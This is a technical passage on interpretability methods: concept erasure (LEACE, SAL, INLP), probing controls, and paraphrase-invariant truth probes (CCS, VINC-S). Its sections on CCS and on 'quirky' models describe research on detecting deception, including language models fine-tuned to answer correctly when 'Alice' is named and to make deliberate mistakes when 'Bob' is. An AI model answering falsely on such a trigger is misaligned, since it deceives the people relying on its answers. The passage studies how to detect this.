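In LLaMA 7B, scrubbing with LEACE raised the loss by 1.04 bits per byte, and SAL raised it by 2.55. Both methods guard the same labels, so an experimenter who had only SAL would have estimated the importance of part of speech to be about two and a half times as high. *LEACE* attributes the difference to collateral damage. At the first layer, the two methods have the same kernel and lose the same information, so the extra damage there must come from how SAL changes the rest of the representation. SAL ignores correlations between coordinates, and because it has no constant term, it also shifts the mean.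 LEACE's 1.04-bit increase may also include similar damage.

Random removal is a rather lenient control. It removes fewer than 20 of LLaMA 7B's 4,096 dimensions at each layer, and a random subspace of that size contains, on average, less than half a percent of any vector's squared length. The directions that carry part of speech may contain far more of it. The control therefore shows that removing a few random dimensions is harmless, but it doesn't show that an edit as large as LEACE's would be harmless.

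### When both controls pass and the conclusion is wrong

The control can instead be too harsh with INLP. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the BERT tests. The table shows word-prediction accuracy, which was 94.1% before any edit.

| Property | INLP | Random, as many as INLP | LEACE | Random, as many as LEACE |
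|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 8.7% | 4.7% | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Part of speech, 45 labels | 14.6% | 4.9% | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Part of speech, 12 labels | 73.0% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 94.0% |

For the first two properties, random removal did more harm than INLP, so the test gave no evidence that BERT used them. But INLP had used 779 and 765 projections on vectors of 768 numbers, and removing that many random directions leaves almost nothing of a vector. With LEACE, erasing the property did more harm than random removal in all three cases, though the effects were much smaller than with INLP. Erasing the 12 parts of speech lowered BERT's score by 21 points with INLP and 4 with LEACE, which suggests that most of the INLP drop came from removing other information.

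Elazar and colleagues used a second control to test whether an eraser had removed only the intended property. They attached the correct label to each erased representation and retrained the final part of the model. If accuracy recovers, the missing property is enough to explain the loss. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated the experiment, supplying grammatical roles brought accuracy back to 87.1% after INLP and 96.6% after LEACE. The LEACE figure is above the original 94.1%, but this is weak evidence of full recovery, since Elazar and colleagues found that attaching labels and retraining adds 3 to 4 points even without erasure.

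Neither control deals with correlated properties. In the version of the thousand-essay example with a noisy stance coordinate, suppose that a fixed part of the model reads only this coordinate, so it uses stance and never style. It classifies 84% of the essays correctly. Erasing style with LEACE subtracts 0.8t from the stance coordinate, and accuracy drops to 62%. In a model with thousands of dimensions, removing one random direction would barely change the stance coordinate, so the first control passes. For the second control, the analyst supplies the style labels and refits. The new classifier can add 0.8t back and also use style as a clue, so its accuracy rises to 91%. Both controls therefore support the false conclusion that the model relied on style.

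### Activations that no text produces

The last row of the scrubbing table gives the score of a predictor that uses only how common each word is. SAL made all four models worse than that, and LEACE did the same to Pythia 12B. Those models must have been processing the edited representations badly, because losing all information about the context would not by itself make a model worse than this predictor.

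*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that three common ways of editing activations all produced activations outside the model's natural distribution. The paper didn't test erasers, but the same thing happens in the essays with exact codes. LEACE moves a formal supporter from (1, 1) to (0.2, 0), although every real essay has a style coordinate of 1 or −1.

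Such an edit can be harmless, for example if it changes only directions that later layers do not use. To show how it can mislead, Grant and colleagues built a small network with three hidden units, each of which outputs zero when its input is negative. The network assigns an input to class A if the units' outputs add up to more than zero. Real inputs from class A activate the first or the second unit, and real inputs from class B activate none. The third unit computes h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄, which is never above zero for a real input.

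The researchers then added the difference between the class means, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the two class B inputs. The network assigned both results to class A, but this does not prove that the direction carries the class. One of the inputs had moved from (0, 0, 1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), where the first two units output 0 and the third outputs 0.5. The answer therefore came entirely from the third unit, which no real input activates. When they moved the edited vector to the nearest mixture of real class A inputs, the effect disappeared.

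An edit can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the network, the same edit gave the expected answer until an extra input rose above 0.75, when the network chose a third class. Without the edit, it would have done so only once that input reached 1. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far an intervention moves the activations and testing it in varied contexts. Such testing may still miss some effects, since nobody can test every context.

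### A geometric account

In *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023) measure what a subspace contains by its effect on the model's predictions, without training a probe. They split each representation into a part inside the concept's subspace and a part orthogonal to it.

Correlation can also make a correct erasure look incomplete. Guerner and colleagues give the example of a model that produces only two verb forms, "goes" with probability 0.7 and "walk" with probability 0.3. One coordinate stores whether the verb is singular or plural, and another stores which verb it is. Removing the first coordinate is the right edit, but the remainder still has all 0.88 bits of information about number, because the verb determines the number. Requiring zero bits would force the eraser to remove the verb as well. They therefore pair the concept part of one context with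 the remainder of another, chosen independently, and measure the information in these mixed representations. This amounts to the second goal for an eraser of style, which is to remove (0, 1) and leave the stance code intact.

They define four properties of an ideal split:

- Erasure: the remainder has no information about the concept.
- Encapsulation: the concept part has all of it.
- Containment: the concept part has no other information about the next word.
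- Stability: the remainder keeps all other information about the next word.

LEACE averaged 0.64 for erasure, 0.50 for encapsulation, 0.77 for containment and 0.83 for stability, where 1 is ideal. The tests covered grammatical number in English, gender in French, and opinions about food, service, noise and ambiance in restaurant reviews. Guerner and colleagues could not tell whether the low scores came from correlated features or nonlinear encoding. Their mixed representations are also ones the model would not normally produce, so the measurements depend on the third premise of amnesic probing.

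The same split also lets researchers set a concept instead of erasing it, by swapping in the concept part from a context with the desired value. For grammatical number in English, this made GPT-2 and Llama 2 assign a higher probability to the chosen verb form almost as often as the unedited models do to the correct one. The method failed for grammatical gender in French.

They also compared setting an opinion with erasing it on CEBaB, a collection of restaurant reviews in which people rewrote each review to change one opinion. The rewritten reviews show how a sentiment classifier responds to the change. On a five-star rating scale, setting the opinion instead of erasing it reduced the distance in direction between the estimated and real effects (0 is perfect) from 0.77 to 0.58 for BERT and from 0.83 to 0.59 for the related model RoBERTa. For GPT-2, the distance stayed at about 1.

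Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, also found that setting a property works better than erasing it. They edited BERT's representation of whether a subject is singular or plural in sentences like "the boy with the keys [blank] the door", and checked the results with probes trained on unedited representations. They scored completeness from 0 to 1 by how close the probe's output was to the intended one, which after erasure is 50% singular and 50% plural. The erasure methods INLP and RLACE scored 0.33 and 0.30 in the last layer. AlterRep, which pushes each representation across the boundaries of INLP's classifiers, scored 1.00. It changed the representation of the other noun's number ("keys") only slightly more than INLP did.

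These scores probably make erasure look worse than it is. A probe that confidently answered "singular" or "plural" at random would have a completeness of 0, even though its answers revealed nothing. Canby and colleagues suspect the problem lies in the idea of erasing number. "Boy" has a plural counterpart, but no English noun lacks number, so no real sentence shows what the erased representation should look like.

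### A benchmark with known effects

*LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon et al., 2026) builds a benchmark from synthetic texts to compute the effect of each concept on a model and compare it with an estimate from LEACE. In one of its three datasets, a classifier has to identify a disease from a post on a medical forum. A causal model draws a disease and then the symptoms that follow from it. GPT-4o writes the post from the symptoms, a template and some facts about the writer. For the counterfactual, the researchers change one symptom, work out what else changes in the causal model, and have GPT-4o rewrite the post with everything else fixed. The true effect is the difference between the classifier's outputs on the two posts. The LEACE estimate is the difference between the classifier's outputs before and after LEACE erases the symptom.

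The error in the table averages three measures of distance between the estimated and true effects, so 0 is perfect. Order-faithfulness is the fraction of the time a method puts the effects of two changes in the right order, so 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.5.

| Method, on disease detection | Error | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| A language model rewrites the post | 0.67 | 0.36 |
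| Matching with similar posts | 0.36 | 0.75 |

The matching method searches for existing posts that have the new value of the symptom and are otherwise similar. It measures similarity with a model fine-tuned on the same task. Toker and colleagues tested LEACE on only three of the five classifiers, so the averages are not strictly comparable, but the gap is large. LEACE was better at picking out the symptoms that matter most overall. For one classifier, two of LEACE's top three symptoms were correct.

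The researchers did not apply LEACE to the other two datasets, which concern CVs and violence against nurses. They argue that erasure is ill-defined for concepts with no "absent" value. Unlike a symptom, which can be absent, gender and occupation change from one value to another.

Erasing a symptom also differs from making it absent. If 30% of posts report a headache, LEACE moves the mean of the posts with headaches and the mean of those without to the overall mean, which is 30% of the way from the second to the first. It therefore changes even the posts without headaches, which may account for some of the error.

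### An essay with no stance

An essay can have the stance label "none" for different reasons. It might be about something else, set out both sides without choosing, describe the policy without judging it, or come from a writer who can't decide. A model could respond differently to each kind of essay, and an erased representation need not resemble the representation of any of them.

LEACE erases the stance code by setting it to the collection's mean for every essay, so the result depends on the mix of essays. In the thousand essays, the mean is 0, halfway between support and opposition. If 800 of the essays had supported the policy and 200 had opposed it, the mean would have been 0.6. A later layer that uses the stance code would then receive mild support for the policy, and the analyst would record the resulting behaviour as the model's behaviour without a stance.

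A narrower claim avoids some of this. Guerner and colleagues left out words with no grammatical number when they fitted their erasers, so the erasers removed only the distinction between singular and plural. An eraser fitted to supporting and opposing essays likewise removes the distinction between the two sides. If the other premises hold, a change in behaviour after erasure shows that the model used that distinction, but not how the model would treat a neutral essay.

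Style is harder still, because every essay has some wording and some length. It makes more sense to ask how the output would change if a formal essay were casual, and the analyst needs a casual version of the same essay to answer that.

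## Probes that look for what stays constant across paraphrases

Suppose an analyst has a casual version of every formal essay and a formal version of every casual one, each with the same argument as the original. The analyst can then use these pairs to look for stance without style labels.

### Variance within a meaning and between meanings

Paraphrase invariance is the requirement that a probe's score stay the same when someone rewords a text without changing its meaning. To measure it, we can group the wordings of each statement into a cluster. The within-cluster variance is the variance of a probe's scores inside a cluster, averaged over the clusters. The between-cluster variance is the variance of the clusters' mean scores. A good probe has little variance within clusters and a lot between them.

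If stance and style are coded exactly, an essay and its rewritten version are at (s, 1) and (s, −1), with mean (s, 0). A probe with weights w₁ on stance and w₂ on style therefore has a within-cluster variance of w₂² and a between-cluster variance of w₁². For the earlier least-squares probe, with weights of 0.26 and 0.59, the variance would be 0.35 within clusters and 0.07 between them, so about 83% of the variance in its scores would come from wording. This probe had looked better than the stance-only probe on the original essays.

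Invariance alone is too easy to satisfy. A probe with all its weights at zero gives every text the same score. Requiring the weight vector to have length one doesn't help, because the probe can put all its weight on a coordinate that is the same for every text. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, a thousand essays and their rewritten versions give a thousand difference vectors, which span at most 1,000 dimensions. That leaves at least 3,096 dimensions orthogonal to all the differences. A probe along any direction in that space gives each essay the same score as its rewritten version, whatever the direction represents.

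The between-cluster variance rules out constant probes, but it doesn't single out stance. If the statements cover several subjects, topic may vary between clusters far more than stance does. The analyst therefore needs another way to specify which difference in meaning the probe should find.

### The same voice on different telephones

Speech researchers faced a similar problem years earlier. A system that checks whether two recordings come from the same speaker can be misled by the telephone or the line, which they call the channel. Alex Solomonoff, William Campbell and a colleague described nuisance attribute projection in 2005 as a way to remove such effects. Vesnicer and Mihelič (2008), in *The Likelihood Ratio Decision Criterion for Nuisance Attribute Projection*, set out the steps:

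1. Turn each recording into a vector.
2. Average the vectors of each speaker, so that the effects of different channels roughly cancel out.
3. Subtract the speaker's average from each of that speaker's vectors, which leaves mostly channel effects.
4. Find the directions in which these remainders vary most, using principal component analysis (PCA), and project them out of every vector.

The method requires labels showing which recordings share a speaker, but not which telephone was used. In the essays, the argument corresponds to the speaker and the style to the channel. Subtracting each pair's mean leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the method removes the direction (0, 1) and keeps the stance code intact. LEACE, fitted to the original thousand essays, would have removed (0.8, 1) because stance and style were correlated in them. Rewriting every essay in the other style breaks that correlation.

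Vesnicer and Mihelič also state that the method assumes the effects of speaker and channel add linearly, and that the channel varies in only a few directions, which do not overlap with the speaker's. Otherwise, they point out, a change of channel could make one speaker look like another.

Removing directions can hurt performance when the vectors have few dimensions. In *Variability Compensated Support Vector Machines Applied to Speaker Verification*, Karam and Campbell (2009) instead added a penalty that discourages a classifier from using the nuisance directions. A penalty of zero leaves the classifier unchanged, and an infinite penalty has the same effect as projecting those directions out. On vectors of 300 numbers, projecting out 50 or 100 directions performed poorly, while a moderate penalty worked well. The penalty leaves the nuisance directions in the vectors, so a classifier trained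 without it could still use them.

The older method remains useful. Hosseini-Kivanani (2026), in *Simple Language Normalization Wins*, used it to recognise speakers who switch languages. She used the differences between the same person's recordings in two languages to choose which directions to remove from vectors of 256 numbers. Removing 30 directions lowered the equal error rate, at which false matches and missed matches are equally common, from 2.70% to 2.18%. Removing 50 was slightly worse, probably because the later directions also carried information about the speaker.

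Those figures come from the same speakers used to find the directions, so they may overstate the improvement. On new speakers and languages, the challenge's error score fell from 8.92 to 8.40, a relative improvement of 6% rather than 19%.

Speech researchers also developed an alternative to projection called within-class covariance normalization. *NAP and WCCN* (Kajarekar and Stolcke, 2007) compares the two methods. Both start from the covariance among recordings of the same speaker. Projection removes the directions with the most within-speaker variance, while normalization keeps every direction but gives less weight to those with more of that variance.

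### Contrast-consistent search

Neither method specifies which difference in meaning to look for. Negation provides one, at least for truth, because a statement and its negation cannot both be true. Collin Burns and colleagues used this idea in 2022 to develop contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method for finding a truth direction without labelled examples.

CCS starts with contrast pairs. A researcher runs the model twice on a question such as "Does the policy lower rents?", once with "Yes" appended and once with "No". This gives two representations, x⁺ for "Yes" and x⁻ for "No", only one of which comes from a correct text.

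The most obvious difference between the two statements in each contrast pair is the final word, "Yes" or "No". To remove it, CCS subtracts the mean "Yes" representation from every "Yes" representation, and the mean "No" representation from every "No" representation. Both groups then have a mean of zero, so the data linearly guard the difference between "Yes" and "No".

A linear probe with a sigmoid, a function that turns any score into a number between 0 and 1, then assigns probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ to the two texts. Training minimises the average over all pairs of

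[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term rewards consistency, because the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1. The second rewards confidence. If the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. A probe that always outputs 0.5 is consistent, but its loss is 0.25. The best constant probe outputs 0.4 and has a loss of 0.20. The confidence term therefore prevents the constant solution, as between-cluster variance does for paraphrases.

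CCS still needs some labels, because reversing every answer of a consistent probe leaves the loss unchanged and the researcher has to decide which end of the direction means "true". Even using labels only for this choice can make a bad probe look good. Fabien Roger found that some probes with random weights reached a high AUROC when their sign was chosen using labels.

### The most prominent feature

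Farquhar, Varma and colleagues tried to use CCS to detect deception and concluded that it finds whichever feature is most prominent in the data. They proved that for any way of sorting claims into two classes, some probe sorts them that way with zero loss. This probe outputs p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for every claim in one class, and the reverse for the other. The loss therefore does not favor truth over any other classification. The proof does not guarantee that a linear probe can produce every such classification, so experiments are needed to determine whether CCS goes wrong in practice.

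In one experiment, they appended "banana" to both texts in half of the contrast pairs and "shed" to both texts in the other half. CCS, PCA and k-means often learned to separate "banana" from "shed" instead of true from false. A probe that simply detected "banana" would be inconsistent, because it would give both texts in a "banana" pair a probability near 1.

Commenters on the researchers' post offer an explanation. Let a be +1 for "Yes" and −1 for "No", and let b be +1 for "banana" and −1 for "shed". Subtracting the group means removes a coordinate that stores a. But the model may also have a coordinate that stores the product a × b, whose mean is already zero in both groups. That coordinate equals b in the "Yes" text and −b in the "No" text. A probe that reads it gives p⁺ near 1 and p⁻ near 0 for every "banana" pair, and the reverse for every "shed" pair. These outputs are consistent and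 confident but unrelated to whether the claim is true.

Formality could cause the same failure, since it also stays the same in both texts of a pair. An analyst can avoid adding random words but may not notice a stylistic pattern already in the texts.

CCS also had weak results on ordinary data. On Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, k-means on the differences x⁺ − x⁻ did about as well as CCS and varied much less between runs. The accuracy of CCS depended heavily on the prompt. Asking the model to imagine a very literal professor made CCS much more accurate on a benchmark of common misconceptions.

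Farquhar and colleagues also suspected that CCS might find the beliefs of a person the model was representing instead of the model's own. To test this, they wrote claims that implied a political stance associated with mistaken beliefs. They found only inconsistent, inaccurate predictors, which they thought might have been due to a bug, a weak model or poor generalization. The experiment doesn't settle whether CCS can pick up a stance this way.

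More recent tests did find that methods meant to detect truth can pick up political stance instead. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested CCS, PCA, several kinds of prompting and probes trained on an easier labelled task. One of their datasets, LIAR, contains statements from a fact-checking site, labelled for factual correctness and political stance. The two labels are uncorrelated, so the difficulty differs from the one in the thousand essays.

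Every method's answers agreed better with political stance than with correctness when the prompt asked for stance, and all except ensembles of PCA probes still did when it asked for correctness. An analyst who wanted stance would have been lucky that it was the more prominent of the two properties, since style might be the most prominent in another collection.

Some evidence from the same study suggests that superficial style is a smaller problem. Canavan and colleagues added one distracting feature at a time to solutions of maths problems and measured how often each method picked the correct solution when used with Llama 3.1 8B. Saying that a character agreed with one of the solutions lowered accuracy by more than 10 percentage points for most methods. Extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than 5 points, and a change of tense usually by less than 2. However, these features were unrelated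 to correctness, and punctuation and tense are only a small part of style.

The researchers also mixed maths solutions with normative political claims, which have no agreed truth value. A good truth probe should give such claims middling scores. But the scores for political claims varied almost as widely as those for maths, even with some methods that ranked the maths solutions well. A very high or very low score on a political statement is therefore weak evidence that the probe has found truth.

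### VINC-S, one term at a time

EleutherAI and collaborators began work on a successor to CCS in 2023, partly to make its results less variable. They called it VINC-S, for variance, invariance, negative covariance and supervision. They reasoned that someone who believes a statement should also believe its paraphrases, so a truth probe should be paraphrase-invariant as well as consistent under negation.

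The method uses k wordings of each claim and k wordings of its negation. These form two clusters, whose means, or centroids, are x̄⁺ and x̄⁻. For a probe with weights w, the method adds up four quantities:

- Variance is the variance of the centroids' scores, wᵀ[Cov(x̄⁺) + Cov(x̄⁻)]w. It rewards probes that distinguish between claims.
- Invariance is minus the average within-cluster variance of the scores, for claims and negations together. It penalises probes that react to wording.
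- Negative covariance is −wᵀ[Cov(x̄⁺, x̄⁻) + Cov(x̄⁻, x̄⁺)]w. It rewards probes that give a claim a low score when its negation gets a high one.
- Supervision is the variance between the mean scores of true and false examples, for cases where the researcher has some labels.

A small example shows why the first three all matter. Suppose a representation has four coordinates. Stance is +1 or −1 and reverses when someone negates a claim. Style is +1 in half the wordings and −1 in the other half. Topic is +2 or −2 and is the same for a claim and its negation. The fourth coordinate is always 3. If each value is equally common and the coordinates are uncorrelated, the terms are as follows.

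| Coordinate | Variance | Invariance | Negative covariance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stance | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Style | 0 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Topic | 8 | 0 | −8 | 0 |
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the invariance term alone, stance, topic and the constant would all tie at zero. Adding the variance term would make topic score best. Stance scores best only when the negation term is also included.

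In real representations the coordinates are correlated, so the best direction is usually a mixture of them. Each of the four terms has the form wᵀAᵢw for some symmetric matrix Aᵢ, so their weighted sum is wᵀAw, where A = αA₁ + βA₂ + γA₃ + σA₄. The best direction is the unit vector w that maximises wᵀAw.

The solution takes one line of calculus. Setting the derivative of wᵀAw − λ(wᵀw − 1) to zero gives

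Aw = λw.

A vector that satisfies this equation is an eigenvector of A, and λ is its eigenvalue. Multiplying both sides by wᵀ gives wᵀAw = λ, so the best probe is the eigenvector with the largest (most positive) eigenvalue, which may not have the largest absolute value. If the weight on invariance were 5, the style entry in the table would be −10. Style would then be the worst possible choice, even though its entry would have the largest absolute value.

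This calculation always gives the same answer for the same data, apart from the sign, whereas CCS uses gradient descent and can find different probes on different runs. An earlier method by Burns and colleagues is a special case that uses no paraphrases or labels. It finds the direction along which the differences x⁺ − x⁻ vary most. If a and b are the projections of x⁺ and x⁻ onto a direction, the variance of a − b is Var(a) + Var(b) − 2Cov(a, b), so maximising it gives equal weight to variance and negative covariance.

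Before this calculation, EleutherAI used LEACE to erase from the representations both whether a text was the positive or negative half of its pair and which paraphrase template it used. In the example, erasing the template would set the style coordinate to zero. Every claim appears in every template, so stance and template are uncorrelated and the erasure would not damage stance. LEACE removes only the average shift that a template causes across all claims, but the invariance term can also penalise rewordings that affect different claims differently.

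### Truthful for Alice, wrong for Bob

To test VINC-S, EleutherAI needed models that have the right answer in their representations but don't always output it. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues had built 96 such models for *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023) by fine-tuning eight language models on each of 12 datasets. The models learned to answer correctly when "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a particular mistake when "Bob" did. In the addition task, for instance, a model prompted with "Bob" accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

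In the main test, researchers train a probe on Alice's easiest questions and apply it to Bob's hardest ones. This imitates the case where people can check only simple answers but want to know whether a model is truthful about difficult ones. The easiest and hardest questions are the quarters that rank lowest and highest on a measure of difficulty, such as the size of the smaller number in a sum.

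Mallen and colleagues compared each probe with a weak baseline trained on Bob's answers, which had an average AUROC of 0.53, and a strong baseline trained on the truth in Alice's prompts, which averaged 0.87. They measured how much of the gap between the two baselines each probe closed. The best supervised probe closed 75% and CCS closed 54%. When they trained CCS on all the examples, including Bob's, it closed only 15%, possibly because the difference between Alice's and Bob's answers then competed with truth as the most prominent feature.

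EleutherAI tried many combinations of weights for VINC-S, and the best reached a transfer AUROC of 0.648, averaged over all layers. A probe along the difference between the means of true and false examples reached 0.63, and the main direction of x⁺ − x⁻ reached 0.611. These figures are for a version in which all the paraphrases shared a standard frame.

The best settings all included the variance term but not the negative covariance term, which lowered the scores. EleutherAI wrote that paraphrase invariance "might be slightly useful". At the earliest layer where probes worked well, nearly all settings that included variance performed alike. The group concluded that the results did not show a convincing improvement over the simpler methods.

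Even the gain of 0.018 over the difference of means may be overstated, because it comes from comparing the best of many settings with a single fixed baseline. The evaluation averaged every method's scores over the paraphrases, which may have given the simpler probes some of the benefit that the invariance term was meant to provide. The probes may also have performed worse because they used representations from the "Yes" or "No" token, where fine-tuning had not trained the models to do anything in particular.

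Still, the benchmark is a poor test of whether invariance can separate stance from style. The probe has to generalize from Alice to Bob and from easy questions to hard ones, and rewording a question changes neither the person nor the difficulty. A probe could be unaffected by wording and still fail on Bob's questions. In the essays, however, the analyst wants a probe that wording doesn't affect.

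EleutherAI also mentions that Burns and colleagues found paraphrase invariance unhelpful in 2023, when they trained strong models on weaker models' answers. But it suggests trying again with more capable models, which may be more consistent across wordings.

### A ratio instead of a difference

VINC-S subtracts the variance within clusters from the variance between them. Dividing instead can select a different direction. Suppose one direction has a variance of 10 between clusters and 4 within them, and another has 3 and 0.5. Subtraction gives 6 and 2.5, so it selects the first direction. Division gives 2.5 and 6, so it selects the second, which varies less with wording relative to how much it varies with meaning.

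In *Invariant Features in Language Models*, Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026) use the ratio. They built 1,400 groups of sentences, each with an original, 20 paraphrases and 20 variants with a different meaning. One paraphrase of "What is the official language of France?" is "Which language holds official status in France?". Some paraphrases also switch between formal and casual wording. Half of the variants with a different meaning stay close to the topic, such as a question about France's currency, and the other half move to an unrelated topic.

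For each group, the method takes the difference between the representation of each variant and that of the original. It computes one matrix from the differences for paraphrases, S_p, and another from those for changes of meaning, S_c. It then looks for the directions v with the largest ratio

vᵀS_c v / vᵀ(S_p + εI)v.

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The solutions satisfy S_c v = λ(S_p + εI)v, a generalized eigenvector problem. Solving it amounts to rescaling the space so that paraphrases vary equally in every direction, then finding the directions in which changes of meaning produce the most variation. The speech researchers' normalization rescales vectors in much the same way. The top directions span what Dasgupta and colleagues call the invariant subspace.

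The small number of examples is a concern. The method finds the directions for each group from 10 paraphrases and 10 meaning-changing variants, and keeps the rest for testing. Ten paraphrases span at most ten of the thousands of dimensions. In every direction outside that span, their measured variance is zero, so with an ε of 0.0001 even a small change of meaning produces a very large ratio. A direction can thus rank highly just because the ten paraphrases happened not to vary along it. The method also usually keeps 32 directions, although ten meaning-changing variants can give at most ten of them a ratio above zero.

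Results on held-out sentences are somewhat reassuring. Dasgupta and colleagues replaced the part of a sentence's representation inside the invariant subspace with the same part from another sentence. They measured the effect on the model's next-word probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when nothing changes. In Llama 3 8B, the divergence was 0.040 when the replacement came from a paraphrase and 0.360 when it came from a sentence with a different meaning. The other eight models gave similar results, and keeping 1, 10 or 32 directions made little difference.

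Dasgupta and colleagues think the rest of the representation still contains some meaning mixed with surface form. In Llama, replacing it with the corresponding part of a paraphrase gave a divergence of 0.138, and using a sentence with a different meaning gave 0.114. Both numbers should have been close to zero if it contained only wording that had no effect on the model.

They then used the invariant subspace to identify models. They ran an unknown model on a prompt, projected its representations onto the invariant directions at several layers, and joined the results into one vector. They identified the unknown model as the known model whose vector for that prompt was most similar. The method requires access to the unknown model's internal representations, so it cannot be used to identify which model wrote a text from the text alone.

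The table gives the average percentage of correct matches for Llama, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and Gemma. The subtraction method is contrastive PCA, which finds the main directions of S_c minus a multiple of S_p. Distilled models are smaller models trained to imitate the originals.

| Method | Original models | Fine-tuned models | Distilled models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio | 95.45 | 94.20 | 92.25 |
| Subtraction | 89.33 | 87.53 | 84.65 |
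| PCA | 86.08 | 83.98 | 81.25 |

The ratio beat subtraction by 6 to 8 points. But identifying a model is an indirect test of paraphrase invariance, because models can also differ in how they represent style. A subspace that mixed style with meaning might work just as well for identifying them.

The choice of contrasts also limits what the method can find. Asking about France's currency instead of its language changes the question's topic rather than a stance on it, so the resulting directions may track topic, as the variance term did in the VINC-S example. To look for stance, an analyst would need meaning-changing variants that argue the opposite side of the same question in the same style.

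## When paraphrases are enough to separate stance from style

Rewording an essay gives two texts that ideally differ only in style. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma et al., 2021) proves that such pairs can be enough to recover the content, even when content and style are strongly correlated. Text meets some of the proof's premises better than others.

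### Why unpaired texts are not enough

Without pairs, labels or further assumptions, even unlimited text isn't enough to identify the factors that produced it. Suppose stance s and style t are independent, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Then u = (s + t)/√2 and v = (s − t)/√2 are also independent and have the same normal distribution. A process that starts from u and v, computes s and t, and then writes the essay produces the same distribution of essays as one that starts from s and t. An analyst who sees only the essays can't tell the two processes apart, even though changing s alone changes both u and v.

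Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved more generally that any two or more independent continuous factors can all be mixed together in infinitely many ways without changing the distribution of the data. The proof covers only independent factors, but the researchers expect a similar result for dependent ones. They also trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets, using methods designed to separate factors. The random seed and settings seemed to matter more than the method, and the researchers could not identify the good models without labels.

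Some assumptions can replace pairs. In *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence*, Timilsina, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) consider several collections of data, where the analyst knows only which collection each item comes from. They assume that content has the same distribution in every collection and that style does not. Under some further conditions, the analyst can then recover content even if style depends on it. Recovering style as well requires that small changes in content and small changes in style move the data in perpendicular directions.

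Splitting the thousand essays into a formal collection and a casual one would break the first assumption, because 90% of the formal essays support the policy and only 10% of the casual ones do. Any code for stance would be distributed differently in the two collections, so the method would have to leave stance out of the content. The method would be better suited to two magazines whose contributors were equally divided over the policy but whose editors preferred different styles.

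### The premises of the theorem

The proof by von Kügelgen and colleagues was motivated by images, where a pair consists of a picture and a cropped or recoloured copy. Applied to text, with c for the content and t for the style (each may be several numbers), its premises are:

1. Content and style produce the text through a smooth, invertible process, x = f(c, t). Two different combinations never give the same text.
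2. Rewording leaves c exactly as it was.
3. Every style variable has some chance of changing, though not necessarily in every rewording. When it changes, it can take any value close to its old one.
4. Every combination of content and style can occur, however rarely.

The analyst trains an encoder g, a network that turns each text into as many numbers between 0 and 1 as there are content variables. Training minimises

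the average of ‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖², minus H(g(x)),

where x̃ is the reworded text and H is the entropy of the outputs, which is highest when they spread evenly over the available range. The first term rewards giving both versions the same output. The second prevents the encoder from collapsing, that is, from giving every text the same output. With unlimited data and a perfect minimum, g(x) is an invertible function of c. It therefore contains everything about the content, and nothing about style except what the content itself implies.

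The proof starts by constructing a perfect encoder, which reads c and rescales it so that the outputs spread evenly. Any other encoder that reaches the minimum must also give both versions of a text the same output and spread its outputs evenly.

Second, suppose the output depended on some style variable. Because everything is smooth, the output would rise or fall steadily over some small interval of that variable. The third and fourth premises imply a positive probability that the original falls in one half of the interval and its rewording in the other. Their outputs would then differ, which contradicts the first step.

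Third, the outputs now depend only on c and spread evenly over a space with the same number of dimensions as c. An earlier mathematical result implies that the map from c to the outputs is invertible.

The argument does not assume that content and style are independent. Content may cause style, as when a strong opinion leads someone to write heatedly. But the argument does require that style not cause content, because otherwise a change of style would change the content too.

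von Kügelgen and colleagues checked this in a simulation with five content variables and five style variables. When style depended partly on content, the encoder's output explained 99% of the variance in content and 80% of the variance in style. The second figure doesn't contradict the theorem, since content itself predicted style, just as an exact stance code predicts formality in 90% of the essays. Some of it may still be leakage. When the variables were correlated only within each block, so that content did not predict style, the output still explained 37% of the variance in style. The researchers' explanation is that correlated content variables fit into fewer dimensions, which leaves the encoder room for style.

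The number of dimensions therefore matters. With too few, the encoder learned only a mixture of the content, and with too many, it also encoded style. *Content-Style Learning from Unaligned Domains* (2024) notes that existing proofs assume the right numbers of dimensions are known, which they aren't in practice.

### What the theorem leaves open

An invertible function of the content need not be linear. Suppose the content consists of stance s and a topic variable u, which are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and u is normally distributed. An encoder could output u and s + u², suitably rescaled. This loses no information, because subtracting u² from the second number gives s. But a linear probe can't compute u², so the best it can do is read the second number, whose correlation with stance is only 0.58. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee a stance direction. In the simulation,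 however, linear regression recovered content almost perfectly.

The theorem also doesn't separate stance from the rest of the content. The encoder keeps everything that rewording doesn't change, including the topic, the facts cited and the examples. If supporters of a policy mostly write about its costs and opponents about its fairness, a stance probe can learn to detect which of these an essay discusses, and adding paraphrases will not reveal the mistake. The analyst would need essays from both sides that argue on the same grounds.

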